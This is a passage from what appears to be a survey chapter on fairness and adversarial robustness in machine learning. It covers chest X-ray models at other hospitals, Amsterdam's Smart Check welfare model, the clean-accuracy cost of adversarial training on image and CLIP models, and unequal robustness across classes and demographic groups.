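All of these methods assume that the makeup of each group stays the same. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this assumption is least safe for the smallest groups. Fifty-six photographs are unlikely to cover every way a waterbird can look on land. When they divided standard datasets so that the rare groups looked different in testing than in training, existing robust methods did badly. Their own method trains a model for the worst mix of groups and for changes within each group, allowing larger changes in smaller groups, and it did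 much better on these tests.

### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Moving a medical model to a new hospital changes the mix of patients and what their images look like. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no disease. The researchers compared how often the models missed disease in different groups, because missing a disease can delay treatment.

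The researchers first tested whether the models had picked up demographic information by freezing each network and training a simple classifier to predict patients' age, sex or race from the network's internal representation of the X-ray. The classifier performed well above chance. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases reported. The fairness gap between the oldest and youngest adults reached 30 percentage points. This pattern suggests that models use demographics as a shortcut to a diagnosis, although a model can encode a patient's age without using it.

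The standard remedies worked on new images from the Boston dataset. The rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO closed this gap, as did a two-network method that discourages a model from encoding the patient's group, like the one Zhao and Gordon used on census data. Neither made the models noticeably worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. But for some tasks the fairer models had lower average precision. Their calibration also differed more between groups, as we would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

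The results at other hospitals were much less consistent. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere. Models that were fairer in Boston often weren't. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute:

| Correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
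| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation was 0.98 for fairness across age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, so a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would have got one that was also very fair elsewhere. For fairness across combinations of sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung, it was −0.50, so the same strategy would have tended to pick a model that was less fair elsewhere. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, so the results on race cover just one other hospital.

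Yang and colleagues explain such changes by writing the gap at the new hospital as the gap at the old one plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changed. One model, trained in California, misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness constraint imposed in California couldn't have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to remove.

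Even without data from the new hospital, developers can make a model more likely to stay fair there. Among models of acceptable accuracy, choosing the one that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A plausible reason is that a small gap can result from errors that happen to cancel out at one hospital, while a model that encodes less about age or race is less able to misuse them as shortcuts at the next. Yang and colleagues note an exception for breast cancer, where a model shouldn't ignore sex because it is a real cause of differences in risk.

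Better training data may help too. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports fairness gains from adding computer-generated images to the training set, in tests that included chest X-rays from a second source. Using one large general-purpose model everywhere doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested such a model on five chest X-ray datasets from different countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than they were for radiologists.

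### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for a much more contentious purpose, deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers in the city decide whether an application looks suspicious enough. Investigators can then demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

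The city was unusually open about the project and gave reporters the code and aggregate results. Their investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms involved, published the detailed analysis.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city measured fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everybody in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

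The first version failed this test, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By precision, though, Dutch applicants did worse, since 60% of those flagged deserved investigation, compared with 67% of flagged non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between false positive rates and precision.

To fix the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, each Western applicant counts as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25, which keeps each group at 100. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model.

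In tests this removed most of the nationality gap. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register described the model as better than caseworkers at picking applications and more equal in its treatment of almost all the groups tested. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023.

| | Sex wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
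|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men | About equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women | Dutch |

In the pilot, the bias had reversed, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the right ones.

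The training data probably explain the excess flags. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 56%. If half of the training cases were positive but only 7% of real applicants were, a score of 56% would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

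The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a difference at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time. The labels were also partly a matter of opinion, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Smart Check is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test on old data and still be biased in use, but weaker evidence about what went wrong.

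The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable description because the numbers were small. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, and Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case because it published the counts behind its conclusion.

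Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check since March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect narrower groups, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that parents fared worse after the reweighting.

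Stopping the pilot was reasonable given the results, but it didn't make the process fair. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flag women and Dutch people more often. Running both systems on the same applications would have shown which was worse, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the city couldn't make this comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

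### Which changes the shared goal covers

If a model has a low error rate in every group, its overall error rate stays low when the mix of those groups changes, because only the weights in the average change. But error rates within a group can rise when the same inputs start to predict different outcomes. Suppose the bank's model relies on how long people have been in their jobs, and the largest employer of people in group B closes. The model will still rate applicants with long careers there as safe, but many will now default. It used to misclassify 20% of B's defaulters and might now misclassify 35%, which is above the old cap. The bank could not have predicted this from its old records.

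Moving a model to a new hospital usually changes several things at once. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 20% of the Boston images, 39% of those from California and 7.5% of those from Vietnam, and the patients and images also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues' tests can't separate the effects of these changes, so a hospital can't use the tests to predict which kind of change will make a model unfair.

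The hospital can find out whether the model is fair for its own patients by checking each group's error rates before relying on it, and again at intervals afterwards. This requires enough confirmed diagnoses in each group, which are hardest to get for the small groups where the risk is greatest. The hospital may also have to do this testing itself, since Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on data from other hospitals.

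## Whether resistance to attack costs accuracy

In an attack, unlike in a distribution shift, someone picks the most damaging change for each input. Training an image classifier to withstand such changes usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or comes from how developers train the models.

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard test, the attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. The ordinary network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the altered ones.

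### How adversarial training works

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attack:

Minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the attacker's change, which can't exceed a limit ε at any pixel. Group DRO has the same structure, except that it takes the maximum over groups instead of over changes to an input. The training program alternates between two steps:

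1. For each training image, find a damaging change. The program works out which direction of change at each pixel would increase the loss, moves every pixel a little that way, and trims any change larger than ε. It often repeats this ten times.
2. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered images.

### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a task for which no model can be both highly accurate and robust.

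Suppose a model has to tell class +1 from class −1 using 10,001 features. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 are weak, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time. The most accurate model therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

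An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03. A model that uses only the average is then correct about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

A compromise between these two models doesn't help much. Take an attacked example whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the attacker has shifted. It looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The model has to give both the same answer, so it can't be right about both. Those ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, and a model with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong about at most a fifth of them. It is therefore right about at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples, which make up 95% of the data, and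 its robust accuracy is at most 19%. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, the general rule is:

Robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

More data can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple models that classify handwritten digits. As they let a model use pixels that were less predictive, its accuracy on unaltered images rose and its robustness fell.

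With few training examples, however, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images, especially of digits, because the altered images acted as extra training data. With more examples, it lowered that accuracy.

### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

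Robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change could push across its decision boundary. In the earlier example of an attack on the loan model, the ordinary error is 20% and the boundary error is 15%, so the robust error is 35%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

Minimise: loss(f(x), y) + β × maximum over x′ of difference(f(x), f(x′))

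The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the model if its output f changes when the image x becomes a nearby image x′, whether or not the output was right. A larger β puts more weight on stability. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different values:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
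| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness require little loss of accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points and raises robust accuracy by 11, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, clean accuracy falls by about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

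The split doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, since both kinds of error could be zero. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where they can't both be zero. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, each stripe as wide as the attacker's reach. A model that classifies every point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Whether the same trade-off arises with real images depends on how close together their classes are.

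### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances between images in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Attacker's usual limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
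|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance is at least three times the attacker's limit.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

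They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues devised has a trade-off because its classes overlap. Its strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and its other features are normally distributed, so they can take any value. Examples of the two classes can therefore lie arbitrarily close together.

This is a good reply to the claim that the conflict must carry over to real images, but it only proves that a suitable classifier exists. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires every possible image in each class, and a developer has only a sample. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose that accuracy when robust training stops them from using those features.

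Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the problem comes from learning from limited data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. Memorisation may contribute to the problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey research in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* and conclude that memorising unusual examples helps a model's accuracy but weakens its resistance to attack.

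Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, discourages memorisation. When Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES on the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the earlier model can't have reached the best possible trade-off between them. But an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, 2.6 points more than TRADES with dropout.

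### Extra and synthetic images

If limited data causes much of the cost, more data should improve both kinds of accuracy, and it does. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 models with the same network design:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With extra real photographs (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

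The 2023 model also benefited from three years of other improvements, but the first two models come from the same paper, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. Some of the extra photographs can be unlabeled, because the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. One of them has the form:

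Loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and it is smaller when the synthetic images are more realistic.

The formulas showed that the previous best model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger model. With more computing, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on synthetic images did nearly as well, with 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy.

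But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, at least a hundred million times as many as the best model needed. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that developers can't solve the problem just by scaling up current methods.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that their best model had misclassified, and got about 64% right on average. If people would also be right about every image the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The close match could be partly luck, because the study was small and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people.

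Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed what their labels said. For 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, but a change of 0.031 was sometimes enough to make an image look like a different class to people. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument, because distances between the photographs in a dataset overstate how much an attacker has to change an image to make it look like another class. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may also come from the test, which requires a model to keep giving the original label even when it no longer fits the image. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels.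 If so, adversarial training teaches the model some wrong labels.

### CIFAR-10 results in 2019 and now

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best of 2019 without extra data (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best of 2019 with extra data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
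| Current best (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the leaderboard. A variant of that model, called MeanSparse, initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. These scores are upper limits, since someone may always find a better attack.

Compared with the ordinary network in the table, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk from 9.9 points to 1.1. This comparison favors the current robust model, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with the best undefended ones, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. By that standard, the loss has shrunk from about 14.5 points to 5.8. The loss due to robustness itself is probably between 1.1 and 5.8 points, because the best undefended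 models also have other advantages, such as better designs.

Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally bad, the 2019 TRADES model is better than the ordinary network only when attackers alter at least 16% of the images. For the current best model, the threshold is 1.5%, or about 7% when compared with an undefended model that has 99.5% clean accuracy and fails on every altered image. Many systems face fewer attacks than that, although a successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

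Developers at the top of the leaderboard still have to trade clean accuracy against robustness. A system that combines an ordinary network with a robust one has a clean accuracy of 95.2%, higher than the current leader's, but its robust accuracy is only 68.1%. Protection also varies between classes, which the averages don't show. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust network that withstood attacks on 71.9% of ship images but only 21.2% of cat images.

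### Harder image tasks

Robust models lose more clean accuracy when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes instead of 10. Among the robust models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended model of exactly the same design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class.

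ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual test lets attackers change each pixel by only half as much. The average loss of accuracy there was 8.5 points across 30 models. These averages include models from as early as 2019, so they overstate what a developer would lose today. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the median undefended model that uses no extra data and 91.0% for the best one.

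### Models that connect images and text

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The model classifies a photograph by choosing the description that fits it best, so it can handle categories it wasn't trained on. Many chatbots that accept images use CLIP or a similar model to process them.

Adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as much computing power as ordinary training, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, therefore took the already trained CLIP model and briefly trained it further on altered ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues instead trained their model, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using a much larger set of images from the web.

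| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, under attack | ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs), clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

TeCoA seems to reduce clean accuracy very little on ImageNet, but it was trained on that dataset. Clean accuracy falls by almost 58 points on the hard photographs, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss most of the loss.

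Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from their method as "little-to-no". That fits the ImageNet result but not the 31-point drop on the hard photographs. The training data may explain much of that drop, since an undefended CLIP-style model trained on a different web dataset scores only 46.5% on them. ΔCLIP also beats OpenAI's CLIP on some tests, such as recognising sketches. But ΔCLIP is a larger model with different training data, and their comparison doesn't include an undefended model of the same size trained on the same data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of robustness on accuracy.

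*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models that had the same design but different training sets, and found that a larger set did little to improve robustness without quality control.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a robust CLIP cause the loss of accuracy in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. They replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP with those of the FARE version, one at a time, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer alone raised robust accuracy on one set of photographs from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little. The new first layer works partly like a blur filter, removing fine detail that attackers exploit. Replacing the deeper layers reduced both clean and robust accuracy on photographs of flowers, which the FARE version hadn't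 been trained on.

Nie and colleagues therefore left all of CLIP's original parameters unchanged and added only a blur filter and a fixed adjustment near the input. Across 16 datasets, this gave 10.8% higher clean accuracy and 4.4% higher robust accuracy than FARE. The tradeoff remains, because in the layer-by-layer test on ImageNet, replacing even the early layers reduced clean accuracy as robustness rose.

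## Whether resistance to attack is shared equally between groups

Robust networks often protect some image classes much better than others, as with the ships and cats in the previous section. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
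| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 88.7% | 90.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training improves every class's accuracy under attack, but by very different amounts, which creates the gap between classes. On unaltered images, it lowers accuracy for every class and widens the gap between cats and cars from 9.5 points to 28.7.

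Some of that growth may reflect a general rise in errors. Mistakes became 3.1 times as common for cats and 3.4 times as common for cars, so cats did no worse in relative terms. Xu and colleagues considered this explanation and used an artificial task to show that adversarial training can also shift errors from one class to another.

### Why harder classes can lose most

Here is a version of their task with invented numbers. Each image has one score, which averages −2 in the easy class (standard deviation 1) and 2 in the hard class (standard deviation 2). The classes are equally common, and the cutoff that gives the fewest errors is −0.34.

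Suppose an attacker can move any score by up to 1. The scores of easy images are packed closely together, so the attacker can push many of them across the cutoff. Moving the cutoff slightly towards the hard class protects about two easy images for every hard one it exposes. The best cutoff under attack is 0.24.

| | Ordinary cutoff (−0.34) | Robust cutoff (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean error | 5% | 1% |
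| Hard class, clean error | 12% | 19% |
| Easy class, error under attack | 25% | 11% |
| Hard class, error under attack | 25% | 35% |

The average error under attack falls by only about two points, but the hard class's error rises with or without an attack. Xu and colleagues proved that the clean errors always change this way in tasks of this form. Real images don't follow the pattern exactly, since even cars and ships lost some clean accuracy.

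Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found wider gaps between classes after adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same classes tended to be weak whatever the network's design, and changing the training settings made little difference. They concluded that the gaps come mostly from the images. Cats and dogs, for example, share many features, so networks often confuse them, and an attacker presumably needs to change a cat image only slightly to get it labelled a dog.

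### Helping the weakest class

One remedy is to make mistakes on weak classes count for more. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every below-average class and lowered the weight of the others. Accuracy on cats under attack rose by about 7 points, but the average over all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must therefore have lost about 10 points each on average, so the gap narrowed mostly because they got worse.

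Xu and colleagues found one reason why extra weight alone helps so little. When they gave more weight to deer images that an attacker could make the network misclassify, fewer deer ended up near the decision boundary, but the network misclassified more of them even without an attack. They had more success when they also trained the weak classes against larger attacks.

Another approach is to train for whichever class has the highest loss, as group DRO does for groups. Zhi and colleagues used a gentler version, which penalises differences between the classes:

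Minimise: average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

This is equivalent to letting an opponent choose the class weights, with η limiting how far they can move from equal. Suppose nine classes have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 2. With η at 0.25, the hard class gets 25% of the total weight instead of 10%. Putting all the weight on one class would require an η of 9, while Zhi and colleagues typically used values below 1.

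They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Method | Average, clean | Average, under attack | Worst class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| Reweighting and larger attacks (Xu and colleagues) | 83.5% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| Worst-class training | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| Variance penalty | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

Under attack, the variance penalty raised accuracy on the worst class by 13.5 points and barely changed average accuracy. The main loss was in clean accuracy, which fell by 3.2 points.

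Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that the weakest class on the training images isn't always the weakest on new ones, and that reweighting made this mismatch worse. They instead built a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class under attack, and penalised a measure of the table's overall size. After two more passes through the data, accuracy under attack rose from 23.2% to 36.3% in the worst class and from 52.5% to 53.5% on average, so the original network still had room to improve on both measures at once.

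The gain was smaller for a larger network also trained on a million synthetic images. Its worst class rose from 35.1% to 38.6%, while the average fell from 63.3% to 63.0%. The extra data and larger network had apparently already provided much of the same improvement without any fairness method.

These methods have helped little on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, Zhi and colleagues raised accuracy under attack for the worst class from 1% to 2%, and Jin and colleagues raised it from 1% to 4%. Each class has 100 test images, so these gains are one and three more images classified correctly. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes another method that adjusts the weights and training attacks to shift robustness between similar classes.

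*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, April 2026) used the confidence of 22 public robust models to estimate how large a change to its input each could withstand, without attacking them. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. More robust models tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. Their weakest classes weren't necessarily worse off, because doubling the change a model can withstand in every class would also double the gap.

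### From objects to people

The groups so far are the categories of object that the model chooses between. Groups of people are different because they usually aren't the model's possible answers. A lending model chooses between "will repay" and "won't repay", and each outcome includes both men and women. A method that equalises robustness between cats and ships may therefore do nothing for women or Black applicants. Gaps between classes can still endanger people, for example if a driving system is less robust at recognising pedestrians, but we need separate evidence to know whether a model protects groups of people equally.

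Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, used photographs of faces to test whether models resist attack equally well across groups. They said a model has robustness bias if people in one group are much closer to its decision boundary than everyone else, so that a smaller change to the input alters the model's answer. A model can have this bias even if it is equally accurate for every group. In their illustration, a classifier gets everyone right, but an attacker can change its answer for 70% of one group and only 30% of another. With a different boundary, the classifier still gets everyone right, but the attacker can change its answer for 30% of each group.

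Nobody can directly compute the distance to a neural network's boundary, so the researchers estimated upper and lower limits. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary can't be further away than the altered image. Adding random noise and checking whether the network's answer stays the same gives a lower limit.

In one study, researchers trained several networks to sort faces into age groups. On the UTKFace dataset, every fully trained network's predictions were less robust to attack for faces labelled Black than for the rest, and predictions for faces labelled Asian were more robust. On the Adience dataset, there was almost no difference in robustness between men and women. Networks first trained on ImageNet already showed some of these gaps after a single pass through the faces, so part of the bias seems to come from the earlier training.

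These results indicate which groups were less robust more than how large the gaps were, though the two kinds of estimate agreed on which groups were less robust in only about three quarters of the UTKFace comparisons. The summary score divides by everyone in a group, including people whose age the network got wrong even without an attack, so lower ordinary accuracy could account for some of a gap. All these networks had ordinary training, so the study can't show whether adversarial training makes such gaps better or worse. The researchers consider guessing age from faces a flawed task and used it only to show that the bias can exist.

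### Census incomes under attack

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026), Rivas and Frank tested how adversarial training affects different groups of people. They used the same 1994 census data as Zhao and Gordon, in which about 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict who earned more than that, without giving either model a person's sex. The attacker could change six numbers in each record, such as age, education and weekly work hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

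They measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else. Each gap in the table is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points. The last column is for unaltered records.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap in positive predictions, clean | Gap in positive predictions, attacked | Gap in true positive rate |
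|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | +12.2 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | +17.3 |
| Logistic, adversarial with parity limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | +8.0 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | +8.7 |
| Network, adversarial with parity limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

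Attacks on the ordinary models widened the gap in positive predictions by about 5 points. Adversarial training removed 86% of that increase for the logistic model and 90% for the network, but it left the original gap almost unchanged. This is expected because a model whose predictions stay the same under attack also keeps any inequality in them. The original gap was there without any attack, and it is close to the 20-point difference in the recorded outcomes.

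To reduce it, Rivas and Frank added a limit on demographic parity:

(men's average predicted probability − women's average predicted probability)² ≤ τ

During training, the penalty for breaking the limit grows until the model complies. With τ at 0.015, the average probabilities can differ by at most 12 points. The limit roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. Under attack, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for the logistic model and 3.1 points for the network, although both still did better than their ordinary versions.

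Both constrained models did worse than the ordinary versions on unaltered records. By balanced accuracy alone, the constrained logistic model outperforms the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 70% of the records. For the network, the threshold is about 32%.

### How the limit reversed another gap

Before the limit, high-earning men were more likely than high-earning women to get a correct positive prediction. Afterwards, high-earning women were more likely to get one. Rivas and Frank explain how this can happen with an exact identity, which for these base rates is roughly:

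Gap in positive predictions = 31% × gap in true positive rates + 69% × gap in false positive rates + 20% × (women's true positive rate − women's false positive rate)

If the women's true positive rate is 50 points above their false positive rate, the last term is 10 points. If the total gap is then below 10 points, the other two terms must add up to less than zero, so at least one of those gaps must favour women.

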